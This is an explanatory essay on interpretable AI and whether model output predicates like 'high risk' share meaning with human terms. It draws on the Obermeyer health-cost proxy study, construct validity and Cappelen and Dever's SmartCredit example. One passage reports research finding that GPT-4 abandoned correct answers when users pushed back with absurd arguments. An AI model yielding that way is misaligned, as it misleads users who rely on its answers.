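# Interpretable AI and Shared Concepts: Whether People Can Understand the Predicates of the Models They Rely On

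## What it means to understand a model's predicates

Interpretable AI is the part of machine learning research that tries to make models, or at least their results, understandable to people. In machine learning, a program learns patterns from past cases instead of following rules written by hand. Many of these programs classify people and things. A bank's model labels a loan applicant "high credit risk", a court's labels a defendant "likely to reoffend", and a hospital's labels a spot on a scan "malignant". Phrases like these are predicates, which attribute a property to something. Loan officers, judges and doctors read them in the ordinary sense and act accordingly.

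A model can be accurate about something other than what the name of its output suggests, so its accuracy doesn't entitle people to take that name at face value. Being able to follow the model's arithmetic doesn't entitle them to either, because someone can work out a simple sum by hand and still be mistaken about what the result measures. Much of the research on interpretability has focused on the arithmetic and assumed that people understand the words.

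### From past cases to a named category

A classifier is a program that assigns inputs to categories. Suppose a hospital wants one that picks out patients likely to be admitted next year. The developers gather the records of past patients. For each patient, they have some inputs, such as the number of hospital stays (x₁) and medicines (x₂) in one year, and a training label, which is 1 if the patient was admitted the following year and 0 if not. Researchers call this supervised learning. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018) describes it as using pairs of inputs and outputs to produce a model that can predict the output for an input it wasn't trained on.

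One of the simplest such models, logistic regression, computes a score between 0 and 1:

s = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂))

The numbers b, w₁ and w₂ are adjustable. If they are −3, 0.8 and 0.2, a patient with three stays and six medicines scores about 0.65, and a patient with one stay and four medicines about 0.20. Training compares such scores with the labels. A common penalty is −ln(s) when the label is 1 and −ln(1 − s) when it is 0, so for the score of 0.65 the penalty is 0.44 if that patient did go into hospital and 1.04 if not. Training repeatedly adjusts the three numbers to lower the average penalty over the past patients, until it stops falling. The developers then test the result on patients whose records they had held back.

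To turn a score into a category, somebody has to choose a threshold, say 0.5, and name what lies above it, say "high risk". If the hospital later lowers the threshold to 0.15, both patients fall under the name. Whether this changes the extension of "high risk", meaning the set of all things to which the predicate truly applies, depends on what the phrase means. The extension changes if the phrase only means "scores above the threshold". But if it means what a doctor would ordinarily mean, the same patients are at high risk as before, and the hospital is just flagging more people.

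The name doesn't affect the calculation. The developers could head the label column "hospitalised", "unwell" or "column 9", and training would produce the same three numbers. So the word on the screen is no evidence of what the score depends on.

Predicates occur in a model's inputs as well as in its outputs, where they are most visible. "Hospital stay" is a predicate that a clerk or a database designer applied before the model existed, under conventions the model's users may not know, such as whether a night in the emergency department counts. Larger models also have something like predicates between their inputs and outputs. A neural network replaces the single weighted sum with many layers of sums, each taking the previous layer's results as its inputs, and researchers who inspect the numbers in between may find one that rises whenever a picture contains fur. A pattern of activity that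 researchers treat as standing for something is called an internal feature. Researchers name the feature after they find it, and they can get the name wrong.

Knowing what the input words mean is not enough to understand a model either. Lipton gives the example of a model that predicts flu partly from vaccination. The weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy and weak immunity. Although "vaccinated" is a plain word, its weight can be interpreted only in light of the other inputs.

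### Costs in place of needs

Three properties are easy to confuse. The target property is what a model's users want to know about. The training label is the answer recorded in the training data. The tracked property is the property of the inputs that the model's output actually depends on, whatever it is called.

The last two differ in another of Lipton's examples. In a set of pictures where the only orange objects are basketballs, a classifier may end up sorting by orangeness. The labels are correct, and testing on held-back pictures from the same set will not reveal the fault. A gap between target and label is even harder to notice, because a model can reproduce its labels very well and still be useless for its purpose. Such gaps are common because developers often cannot record the target property and must use a measurable proxy instead.

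A well-documented case comes from American health systems, which in the 2010s ran "high-risk care management" programmes that gave patients with complicated illnesses extra attention from nurses and doctors. Places were expensive, so the health systems relied on software to suggest who should get one. By industry estimates, tools of this type covered about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the largest of these tools in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They had its scores, inputs and training objective, which outsiders rarely see.

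Each year the tool scored patients using their insurance claims from the previous year, including age, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. Patients above the 97th percentile were automatically put forward for the programme. For those above the 55th, the patient's doctor received a prompt to consider it. The health systems wanted the patients who would benefit most and assumed that these were the neediest, so the target property was the need for care. The training label was the patient's total medical spending.

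The researchers compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. They wanted to know whether a given score went with the same outcome in both groups, a condition one can write as

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]

Among patients with the same score R, the average of the outcome Y should not depend on race. This was roughly true when the outcome was spending. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 over the year and white patients $4,995. It was not true when the outcome was illness. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3 per cent. Measures of blood pressure, blood sugar and kidney function also indicated worse health among Black patients.

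The score, then, roughly tracked future spending, and did so about equally well for Black and white patients. But spending did not reflect need equally in the two groups. Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, even though everyone in the sample had insurance. Obermeyer and colleagues draw on earlier research for the likely causes, which include obstacles such as transport and child care, and strained relations between Black patients and doctors. Given that difference in spending, a more accurate forecast of costs would not have solved the problem.

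They then trained three new models, varying only the label, and looked at the 3 per cent of patients each model ranked highest.

| Training label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
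| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three models' predictions correlated highly, and each label was defensible, but the proportion of Black patients among the highest-scoring patients nearly doubled between the first model and the last. The study's best-known figure, a rise from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, comes from a simulation, and none of the relabelled models came near it. The simulation swaps healthier white patients above the cutoff for sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin are equally ill.

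Doctors who understood "high need" perfectly well did little to correct the score, although they saw further information about the patients and made many of the enrolment decisions. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with the same scores would have made that share 18.3 per cent, and choosing by predicted illness would have made it 26.9 per cent. Administrative rules also shaped enrolment, so the doctors were not solely responsible for this result.

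When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million commercially insured patients and got the same result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. Using a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and leaving the rest of the model unchanged, reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) reports that New York regulators called on UnitedHealth Group, whose Optum business sold the tool, to stop using it or show that there was no problem, and that the company defended its product. Becker's Hospital Review's *Booker calls on CMS, UnitedHealth, BCBS & more to address bias* reports that in December 2019 two senators, Cory Booker and Ron Wyden, wrote to federal agencies and the five leading health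 insurers to ask what they were doing about this kind of bias.

Later work on the same case suggests that cost is an even worse proxy for health need. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) used the synthetic version of the hospital's records that Obermeyer's team had released to train a simple and a complex model to predict costs. The simple model found more of the patients who went on to have three or more chronic diseases. More inputs improve the forecast of the label, cost, but that doesn't help where cost diverges from the target, need. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) adds that the error rates of the cost proxy differ between patients inside and outside the programme, plausibly because closer supervision itself raises costs. If so, acting on the score changes how well spending measures need.

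The researchers' measure of illness is also a proxy. It counts the chronic conditions that doctors have diagnosed, and people who seldom see a doctor get fewer diagnoses. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) shows that a model trained on doctors' diagnoses of diabetes underestimates the risk of actually having the disease in every group, and more so for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. The true gap may therefore be wider than the one between 4.8 and 3.8.

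### Whether a measurement deserves its name

Social scientists have long had a vocabulary for this problem, and *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought it to machine learning. A construct is an abstraction that nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status or a patient's need for care. To measure one, people link it to things they can observe, which always involves assumptions. A crude measure of socioeconomic status, for example, sets it equal to income, which puts a wealthy artist who earns little near the bottom. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the construct it is meant to capture. Reliability is the consistency of a measurement, so a bathroom scale that reads four kilos too heavy every morning is reliable even though its readings are wrong.

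Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of construct validity, and the health-care tool does badly on several. It has face validity, since sicker people generally cost more and the scores look plausible. It lacks content validity, because costs reflect access to care as well as health. Its discriminant validity is doubtful, because the scores vary with something they should not be measuring. Only 18 per cent of the patients it selected were Black, although the known disparities in health would lead one to expect the opposite pattern. It also falls short on predictive validity, because patients with the same predicted costs differed in health, a related property that the model had left out.

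Convergent validity, or agreement with other measures of the same construct, deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with a measure nobody has properly validated gives a false sense of security. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used health-care risk tools, including this one, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted costs. The ten tools could have agreed closely and still all missed need in the same direction. The usual test on held-back cases can't detect this error either, because it compares the output with the label and not with the target.

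These checks are still not routine. According to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), construct validity has received limited attention in evaluations of AI systems. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses Jacobs and Wallach's scheme to question the use of language models as judges.

The scheme is useful, but it starts from a construct that people have already settled on. Some constructs have several competing understandings, including fairness and perhaps patient benefit, according to Jacobs and Wallach. For these, they ask only that developers state which understanding they are measuring. The scheme also assumes that the score is *supposed* to be about need, and somebody might reasonably ask what makes that so.

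### What "understandable terms" leaves open

In 2017 the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human", a definition many others have since borrowed. Suppose the doctor's screen had read "High risk: heart failure, two emergency visits, six medicines." Doctors know all of these terms, but they would still have taken "high risk" to be about illness when the number behind it was a forecast of spending. Familiar terms are evidently not enough for understanding, yet the display seems to satisfy the definition, which doesn't specify what makes a term understandable.

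Other writers use "interpretable" differently, though none of them closes this gap. Lipton denies that the word names a single concept. Some people who call a model interpretable mean that it is transparent, either because it is simple enough to step through in full, because each of its parts has an intuitive meaning, or because its training procedure has known guarantees. Others mean that someone can explain its outputs after the fact, whatever goes on inside, and this is the only sense in which human beings are interpretable.

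In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) describe interpretation as turning an explanation into a more understandable one. They hold that a neural network's output always has an explanation, because a deduction with a million premises is still a deduction. Complexity makes the explanation harder to understand, and a good summary restores some of that understanding. In a 2022 paper on explaining machine learning decisions, the philosopher John Zerilli treats interpretability as a quality that explanations can have without being complete or even faithful to the computation. He thinks the field is broadly right to prioritize it.

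A three-line summary of a patient's health score might satisfy any of these accounts, and it would tell the doctor why the score was high. But no amount of detail about the weights would show whether a high score means great need, because part of the answer lies outside the model. *Beyond Model Interpretability* (2024) uses the health-care case to argue that some explanations have to come from social structure, because people must know how unequal access to care is in the United States to see why low costs are a poor sign of good health.

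It helps to ask what a person who understood the term would have in common with the model. There are four candidates.

First, two people can share a word without sharing its reference, the thing or property it picks out. For much of the twentieth century, a British accountant could write "billion" to mean a million million, while an American accountant used it to mean a thousand million.

Sharing a reference, the second of these, does not guarantee that people will classify cases the same way. Two clinics can both mean diabetes by "diabetes" and still identify different patients as diabetic, because one tests everyone's blood and the other waits for symptoms.

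People can reach the same verdicts for different reasons. Someone who sorts triangles by whether their sides are equal will agree about every triangle with someone who sorts them by whether their angles are equal. People can also share reasons without sharing the word. Two pathologists with no common language may look for the same signs under the microscope, for the same reasons.

Past agreement on verdicts does not always extend to new cases. The triangle-sorters will agree about triangles they have never seen, and this can be proved. The classifier that responds to orange agrees with a child about every picture in its collection, but they will disagree about the first pumpkin they see. For a model and a doctor there is normally no proof, only a record of past agreement, and that record supports relying on the model in a new case only to the extent that the case resembles the old ones. Lipton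 makes the related point that trust depends on which cases a model gets right as well as how many, since errors on cases that people find easy are a reason to keep people in charge.

In the health-care case, doctors and the tool used the same term, "high risk". They agreed about many patients, since sick people tend to be expensive, and disagreed where illness and access to care diverged. But their reasons differed. A doctor would have pointed to failing kidneys, whereas the score rose with anything that predicted bills. It is harder to tell whether they were referring to the same thing. The tool's "high risk" may have referred to medical need, in which case the tool was often wrong, or to future costs, in which case it was mostly right and its readers misunderstood it. Every number that Obermeyer and colleagues report is compatible with both descriptions. Choosing between them requires a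 theory of what gives an output its content, meaning what it conveys about the world beyond the word or number displayed. Philosophers call such a theory a metasemantics, and they have tried theirs out on an invented lending system called SmartCredit.

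## A refused mortgage: whether "high risk" can mean the same to a bank and a neural network

In *Making AI Intelligible*, first published in 2021, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2024) imagine Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage. A neural network called SmartCredit has given her a score of 550, which the bank counts as high risk. Lucie asks the bank what 550 means, what makes it mean that, and what considerations led SmartCredit to give her that score.

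Most work on explaining AI decisions addresses the last of these. A program that ranked SmartCredit's inputs by their influence might show Lucie that her short time in her present job counted most against her. She would then know something about how the number was produced, but not what it measured. It might be the chance that she will default (fail to repay as agreed), or the mark that an experienced loan officer would have given her. A bank that tells Lucie she is high risk has already given the number a content, even though some engineers would say that a reliable system needs none. Cappelen and Dever want to know what could entitle the bank to do so.

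### Meaning outside the network

Cappelen and Dever think we should look for the meaning of 550 outside SmartCredit, rather than among the weights and sums that produced it. Suppose that a publisher trains a network to predict which subscribers will cancel a magazine and that, by a far-fetched coincidence, its records contain exactly the same numbers, in the same columns, as the bank's. The same training would produce the same weights. Given Lucie's numbers, both networks would compute 550, and an engineer who inspected every connection would find no difference between them. Yet if the networks are about anything, the bank's is about loans and the publisher's is about magazines. The difference must lie in where the records came from and what people do with the results.

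Some philosophers would still look for meaning inside the network, because they hold that a word gets its meaning from its role in reasoning. On this view, anything that follows the rules for "and" means *and*. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reply that a simple electrical circuit follows the same pattern if its output is on only when both inputs are on, even though it may only control a lamp. The pattern is the concept *and* only if the things it connects are already statements that can be true or false.

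Externalism is the view that meaning depends partly on history, surroundings and community. The best-known arguments for it date from the 1970s and concern human speakers.

Saul Kripke's example is the logician Kurt Gödel. All many people know about Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Suppose, Kripke says, that an unknown man called Schmidt had found the proof and Gödel had stolen it. If a name referred to whoever fits its users' beliefs, these people would have been talking about Schmidt all along. Kripke thinks they would still have been talking about Gödel and believing something false about him. He explains this by the name's history. Somebody gave a baby the name, in what Kripke calls a baptism, and others picked it up. Each new speaker who intended to use it as the person they learned it from did referred to the same man.

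Hilary Putnam imagines a planet just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers and taps looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told H₂O from XYZ, and an Earthling and a counterpart there might have had all the same thoughts about what each called "water". Putnam argues that they still referred to different liquids, because each had learned the word from the liquid in their own surroundings.

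Tyler Burge argues that what a person believes also depends on how other people use words. In his example, a patient who has arthritis in several joints tells a doctor that it has spread to the thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints, and the patient accepts the correction. Burge concludes that the patient had a false belief about arthritis, the same condition the doctor was talking about. If the patient had grown up among people who also used the word for ailments of the thigh, the same remark would have expressed a different, true belief.

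In all these cases, people successfully refer to something while knowing very little about it and having some false beliefs about it. This gives some hope that SmartCredit's output could be about credit risk, even though SmartCredit doesn't know what a mortgage is. But Grindrod (2024) cautions in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that even if facts outside a system help fix meaning, as externalism holds, facts inside it may too.

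### Training in place of baptism

As they stand, none of these theories fits SmartCredit. Kripke's speakers intend to use a name as their predecessors did, and Burge's patient defers to a doctor, but nobody supposes that SmartCredit intends anything or defers to anyone. Cappelen and Dever respond that the existing theories are modelled too closely on human beings. Each describes how humans do something that another kind of system might do differently. They propose working out what job the human mechanism does and then looking for whatever does that job in the machine.

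Cappelen and Dever's treatment of names illustrates their method. On one theory of human reference, a speaker keeps something like a mental file for each name, and the name refers to the main source of the information in the file, even if much of that information is false. They adapt this theory so that it doesn't require a mind. In their version, a name in a machine's output can refer to the "dominant causal source" of the information the machine took in under that name during training.

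For predicates such as "high risk" they start from Kripke. A human baptism involves seeing something, pointing to it and deciding what to call it. More generally, they think reference depends on anchoring, an event or process that first ties an expression to the thing or property it is about. Training anchors SmartCredit's "high risk" output. As the developers adjust the weights to fit the labels on many thousands of past borrowers' files, the high-risk borrowers among them shape the weights that produce that output. The bank then runs Lucie's application through those weights, so her score traces back to those borrowers somewhat as a present-day use of "Gödel" traces back to a christening.

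This account leaves room for error, as a theory of meaning must. If "high risk" meant whatever causes SmartCredit to give a low score, no score could be wrong. Anchoring separates what the output refers to from the property the model tracks. The output of the classifier that identified basketballs by their orange color could still refer to basketballs, so flagging a pumpkin would be a mistake.

But everything in the sample that bore the label was both a basketball and orange. Pointing at a sample doesn't determine which of its common properties the person pointing means. Philosophers of language call this the qua problem. High-risk borrowers also have a lot in common besides risk. They may be younger than other borrowers, or live in particular districts. For anchoring to attach SmartCredit's output to risk and not to youth, something has to rule out the other shared properties.

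### Choosing the reading that teaches people most

Cappelen and Dever adapt a principle from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who proposed in 2007 that the right theory of reference is the one on which the people being interpreted know the most. When the speaker is a machine, its knowledge seems irrelevant, so Cappelen and Dever count the knowledge of its interpreters, the people who read its outputs and act on them. Where a theory of content allows several options, they favour the one that gives interpreters the most knowledge.

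Suppose SmartCredit flags 1,000 applicants as "high risk" and 300 of them would default if the bank lent to them all. If "high risk" meant "will default", a bank that believed the outputs would form 700 false beliefs and 300 true ones. Even the true ones would hardly count as knowledge, since the bank could easily have been wrong about each. If the phrase meant "belongs to a group in which about three in ten default", the bank could know this about all 1,000, so the principle selects this weaker reading.

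Taken to an extreme, the principle selects a useless meaning. If "high risk" simply meant "flagged by SmartCredit", the bank would never be wrong. A workable version must therefore consider the value of each piece of knowledge as well as the number of pieces, and people will value them differently. The bank may care most about its losses, and Lucie about whether she can keep up the payments. It isn't clear whose knowledge should settle what 550 means when their interests diverge.

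Still, the knowledge principle gives some guidance on exactly how training anchors an output, including how to treat mistakes in the labels. Suppose borrowers A, B and C were never high risk but were labelled high risk in the training data. One could say that SmartCredit's output refers to high risk and that the data contained three errors. One could also say that it refers to a composite property, being high risk or resembling A, B or C, in which case the data contained no errors. The bank learns more about whether an applicant will repay on the first reading, so the knowledge principle supports it. Kripke similarly allows that "gold" refers to the substance that almost all the original samples had in common, even if a few of them were something else.

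That allowance covers scattered labelling errors, but not a fault that runs through every label. The hospital tool had such a fault because it learned from medical spending, which is a different quantity from the illness its users cared about.

Correct records can also mislead, because default is an event that only imperfectly indicates the condition of being high risk. A careful borrower with large savings may default after a freak accident, and a reckless one may inherit money and repay in full.

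Cappelen and Dever also consider training on invented cases, which developers may use when they have too few real ones or want to protect customers' privacy. If all of SmartCredit's training borrowers were fictional, no real defaulter influenced its weights, and a strict follower of Kripke would have to say that its output has no anchor. Kripke similarly thought that "unicorn" doesn't pick out even a possible species, because the word didn't originate with an actual one. But a network trained on fiction might predict real defaults very well. Treating its outputs as meaningless would then deprive the bank of knowledge, so the principle favours a looser kind of anchoring through the developers, who know what high risk is and wrote the cases accordingly.

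### Two ways of scoring a mistake

Training requires a penalty for wrong answers, and developers can choose between several. Let q be the network's output for "high risk", a number between 0 and 1, for a borrower who truly is high risk. The Brier score, in its two-class form, adds the squared error for "high risk" to the squared error for "not high risk":

(1 − q)² + (0 − (1 − q))² = 2(1 − q)²

The other common choice is log loss, the logarithmic penalty from the hospital-admissions example. For this borrower it is

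−log₁₀ q

when one takes logarithms to base 10.

An output of 0.01 for this borrower is badly wrong, and the penalty is 1.9602 under the Brier score and 2 under log loss. An output of 0.001, which is wrong with more confidence, raises the Brier penalty by less than 2 per cent, to 1.9960, and log loss by half, to 3. Log loss therefore discourages misplaced near-certainty much more strongly, and two networks that learn from the same borrowers under different penalties may classify people differently. Anyone who thinks that training fixes meaning has to decide whether "high risk" means the same thing in both networks.

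The choice of penalty matters less than these figures suggest. Suppose a proportion p of borrowers with the same profile are high risk, and a network gives them all the output q. Its average Brier penalty is 2p(1 − q)² + 2(1 − p)q², which has slope 4(q − p) with respect to q. Its average log loss is −p log₁₀ q − (1 − p) log₁₀(1 − q), which has slope (q − p) / (q(1 − q) ln 10). Both slopes are negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so both penalties are lowest when the network outputs the true probability, q = p.

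The penalties can only disagree about imperfect networks. In the following example, one in ten borrowers with a certain profile is high risk.

| Output for the whole group | Average Brier penalty | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.200 | 0.300 |
| 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.173 |
| 0.10 (the true proportion) | 0.180 | 0.141 |

A network that outputs 0.001 gets a better Brier score than one that outputs 0.25, but a worse log loss. Improving either network would move its output closer to 0.10, so it seems natural to say that their outputs mean the same thing and are wrong about it in different ways.

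### Assessors or defaults

The choice of labels matters far more, and Cappelen and Dever give SmartCredit different labels in different chapters. In their first chapter, it learns from scores that human assessors gave to earlier applicants. In the fifth, where they apply their theory to "high risk", it learns from records of who defaulted. On their account of anchoring, "high risk" would refer to a different property in each version.

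The difference could decide whether the bank has told Lucie the truth. Suppose she is a freelance cellist, and the assessors have always marked freelance musicians down, although musicians repay as reliably as anyone else. A network that learned from the assessors would give her 550, which would correctly describe how assessors rate people like her. The same score from a network that learned from defaults would be a mistake.

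"High risk" might still mean the same to the bank and SmartCredit if both uses trace back to the assessors. They were trying to judge risk, so their phrase refers to risk, however prejudiced they were in applying it. SmartCredit might inherit that reference along with the prejudice, much as later speakers in Kripke's chains inherit a name's reference from earlier ones. But the connection with risk would then come from the assessors' language, and training would only pass it on.

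The hospital tool is a harder case for the theory. Its makers trained it on spending, which would anchor the score to spending. The knowledge principle seems to support the same reading, because the score was a better guide to spending than to illness. So the theory implies that the tool was mostly right and that the doctors misread it. This is an awkward result for a theory meant to explain how people and machines can share contents, given that the health systems bought the tool to find patients in need. Knowledge about need would have been more useful to the doctors than knowledge about spending, as a defender could point out, but no interpretation of a score can give people knowledge that the score doesn't support.

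### Whether the output means anything at all

So far the discussion has assumed that there is a meaning to find. According to Mahant's review, also titled *Making AI Intelligible*, the book's essential premise is that the outputs of these systems seem to have the same contents as the corresponding human words. The book sets out to explain how the outputs come to have those contents, and Mahant describes its results as high-level observations about how such an explanation should go. Several critics reject the premise.

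Hattiangadi and Schoubye do so for large language models, the programs behind chatbots. They argue that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has the right intentions, and that language models cannot have such intentions. In one of their examples, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, and they naturally take her to be talking about that. Yet Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would judge what she said to be false. If so, her intention helped fix what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had practically no way to guess it.

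Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't require an elaborate intention. A child with no notion of linguistic convention can have one, provided that the child's thought about the animal explains the choice of word. They think language models lack even this, because the models have learned only which fragments of text tend to follow which others. If the people who wrote the training texts had spoken a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings, the models would plausibly have ended up with the same weights. The bank and the magazine publisher illustrate the same fact about SmartCredit. Externalists take it to show that meaning comes from outside the network, while Hattiangadi and Schoubye take it to show that the network isn't sensitive to meaning.

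They also address Cappelen and Dever directly, though they criticize the account of names, not the account of predicates. They say a language model has just one vector, or list of numbers, for the name "Muhammad", which millions of people share. Either that vector has no dominant causal source, or its source is a famous boxer, in which case the model refers to the boxer even when it outputs a credit score for another Muhammad. Their more general worry is that everything has causes, and most effects don't represent what caused them.

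The objection about Muhammad is weaker than it looks, because current language models don't keep one fixed vector for each word. As Grindrod explains, they start with one but then replace it with a vector that depends on the surrounding text, so the name gets different vectors in a boxing report and in a letter about a mortgage. The general worry is harder to dismiss, since something can have a cause without being about anything, as a dent in a car door does. Cappelen and Dever could reply that training differs from denting because it corrects the network against labels, and so provides a standard by which later outputs are right or wrong. But people chose that standard, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that any meaning comes from those people.

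Their argument has less force against SmartCredit than against a chatbot, because SmartCredit produces a number and people at the bank attach the words "high risk" to it. Those people have intentions, so when a loan officer writes to Lucie that she is high risk, the sentence means what the officer means by it, whether or not the number means anything. Like a thermometer, SmartCredit provides evidence for a statement that somebody else makes, and the bank needs to find out how good that evidence is.

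Hattiangadi and Schoubye's explanation of why chatbots nevertheless seem to make sense is surprisingly close to the knowledge principle. People interpret the outputs as if a competent speaker had produced them, and so give them what Hattiangadi and Schoubye call ersatz meaning. It is sensible, they say, to choose the interpretation likely to yield the most knowledge or true belief. But they regard this as a useful pretence, and are unsure what would justify the stronger claim that the most useful interpretation gives the output's actual meaning. If their view extends to the hospital tool, the doctors who took its score to be about illness chose an interpretation that served them badly, rather than misunderstanding the score.

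A machine's output might also get its meaning from the texts the machine was trained on. Lederman and Mahowald compare language models to photocopiers. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful although the copier intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree about the photocopy, because the copier preserves what Carson meant, but deny that language models preserve meaning in the same way. The comparison also fits SmartCredit poorly. Even a network trained on assessors' judgements has no assessment of Lucie to copy, so it has to extend those judgements to someone the assessors never met.

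Grindrod offers a different defence of meaningful outputs, while conceding that a program that has learned only to predict text probably has no inner states that represent the world as thoughts do. Such a program would predict an artificial language just as well if the language's words referred to nothing. But Grindrod denies that the program's outputs are therefore meaningless, because the words belong to an existing language, and a system may be able to use them meaningfully by depending on that language. One theory Grindrod applies is Gareth Evans's account of naming practices. On that account, a language model can use a name that a community has established, but it cannot be what Evans calls a producer, one of the people who keep the name attached to its bearer.

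Burge's patient suggests a similar route to shared concepts. Suppose a bank's chatbot treats a payment as a default when it is sixty days late, a loan officer tells it that the limit is ninety, and it follows that limit from then on. It has responded much as the patient did to the doctor, and one could argue that it shares the officer's concept of default despite understanding it imperfectly. SmartCredit doesn't respond to correction in this way between rounds of training, but its task of picking out risky borrowers concerns the world outside language, so it would not have raised a doubt that language models did. Grindrod reports that the philosopher Butlin doubted in 2021 that language models could produce meaningful outputs, because predicting the next word concerns only words, and that Butlin has since modified this position.

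Whether "high risk" gets its meaning from training or from a common language matters to Lucie when the training labels are bad. If the labels anchor the phrase, bad ones can change its meaning, and the bank may end up telling her something true about a property she never asked about. If the phrase keeps its English meaning, bad labels only make the bank's statement more likely to be false. The common-language account seems closer to how people would complain. Lucie would say that the bank was wrong about her, and it would be strange for the bank to reply that by "high risk" it had meant "unpopular with our assessors". But on this account the meaning of the phrase doesn't depend on anything SmartCredit learned, so the meaning gives nobody a reason to trust the score.

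In *ChatGPT Does Not Mean Anything, Yet*, Kim accepts Cappelen and Dever's knowledge principle but uses it to reach the sceptics' conclusion. Kim assumes that people know something only if they could not easily have been wrong about it, a condition philosophers call safety. Research from 2023 found that GPT-4 would give a correct answer and then abandon it when a user objected with an absurd argument. It could also describe a mathematical theory correctly and fail to apply it to simple questions. Users who don't know when the model fails in these ways could easily have received a false answer even when the one they received was true, so they gain no knowledge by taking the outputs to be meaningful. Kim concludes that the outputs mean nothing, since under the principle the correct interpretation is the one that increases users' knowledge, and no interpretation does.

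Newer models have replaced GPT-4, but Kim's argument doesn't depend on those failures, since any system might have weaknesses that its users haven't discovered. The argument does have the strange consequence that a model's sentences could acquire meaning on the day somebody published a thorough study of its errors, although neither the model nor the sentences had changed. Cappelen and Dever might answer that their principle is only a way of choosing between candidate meanings, and that the best candidate can be correct without producing knowledge in the strict sense. Kim concludes that future models will mean something only if companies are more open about how well they perform, including about the results of their own private studies. A lender is well placed to meet that demand, because it can compare SmartCredit's scores with what borrowers later did and learn where the scores are wrong,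 at least among the people to whom it lent.

Cappelen and Dever have since become less confident that a single theory can explain how both people and AI systems produce content. Their earlier strategy was to make existing theories abstract enough to cover both. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024), they allow that AI systems may become too different from people for this to work. In that case, what gives the outputs of a language model such as GPT-3 their content may have no human counterpart. People and machines might still refer to the same things, because different mechanisms can lead to the same reference, but nobody could argue for this by pointing to similar mechanisms.

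If the original theory is right and SmartCredit learned from actual defaults, Lucie, the bank and the network share the phrase "high risk" and its reference. They may still disagree about whether she is high risk, since SmartCredit may be wrong, and the theory doesn't require them to share reasons. Cappelen and Dever acknowledge at the end of their book that they have tried to show how a system could say that Lucie is high risk, but have not explained why she is. Even with full answers to her first two questions, she couldn't check the bank's grounds for refusing her or work out what she could change before applying again.

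## A stop sign detector: whether reliability is enough without shared meaning

If SmartCredit is only a thermometer, Lucie's bank may not need to know what 550 means, or even whether it means anything, as long as low scores go with defaults often enough. On this view, a model's users should ask only how reliable it is.

Cappelen and Dever attribute the view to Alfred, a fictional engineer who builds such systems and sees no use for theories of meaning. In a dialogue with a philosopher, he considers an app that analyses a photograph of a mole and displays "Malignancy chance = 73%". Alfred thinks people are speaking loosely if they say the app has told the doctor anything. The doctor tells the patient that the mole is probably malignant, and the app merely helps the doctor reach that opinion. When the philosopher asks why the words on the screen match the doctor's so well, Alfred answers that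 the programmer chose them, so the programmer is the one speaking.

This answer creates a problem for Alfred. Suppose a programmer changes the display so that the same calculation produces the message "Subject is guilty of second degree murder". If the output means whatever the programmer chooses, the app has become very bad legal software. Alfred finds this absurd, because training made the network a medical detector and new words on the screen don't change that. But he has then conceded that training determines what the output is about, which is close to what Cappelen and Dever believe.

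Alfred's argument is stronger when he stops looking for a speaker. A hammer is useful without meaning anything. A program that beeps when a pedestrian steps into the road is useful if drivers swerve when they hear it, whatever they believe about the beep. The philosopher objects that doctors use medical software to learn something, and nobody uses a hammer for that. The beeper is a good example for Alfred because swerving is the right response almost every time. A doctor may have to weigh the software's output of 73 per cent against other facts, such as that the patient is too frail for surgery or has had the mole unchanged for thirty years. To do that, the doctor has to know what the 73 per cent is the probability of.

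Cappelen and Dever don't claim to have refuted Alfred, and at the end of their book they give him a stronger position, the "No-Content-Just-Evidence view". Their example is StopSignDetector, a neural network for self-driving cars that blinks a small red light when the camera picks up a stop sign. Once the network has learned from enough labelled photographs, people can treat the blinking as evidence of a stop sign without supposing that it means "stop sign".

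### Trusting a process nobody can follow

Process reliabilism, a philosophical theory that Alvin Goldman developed from the 1970s, suits Alfred. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a reliable espresso machine. After a good cup from that machine, the next cup is more likely to be good than it would be after a lucky good cup from a bad machine.

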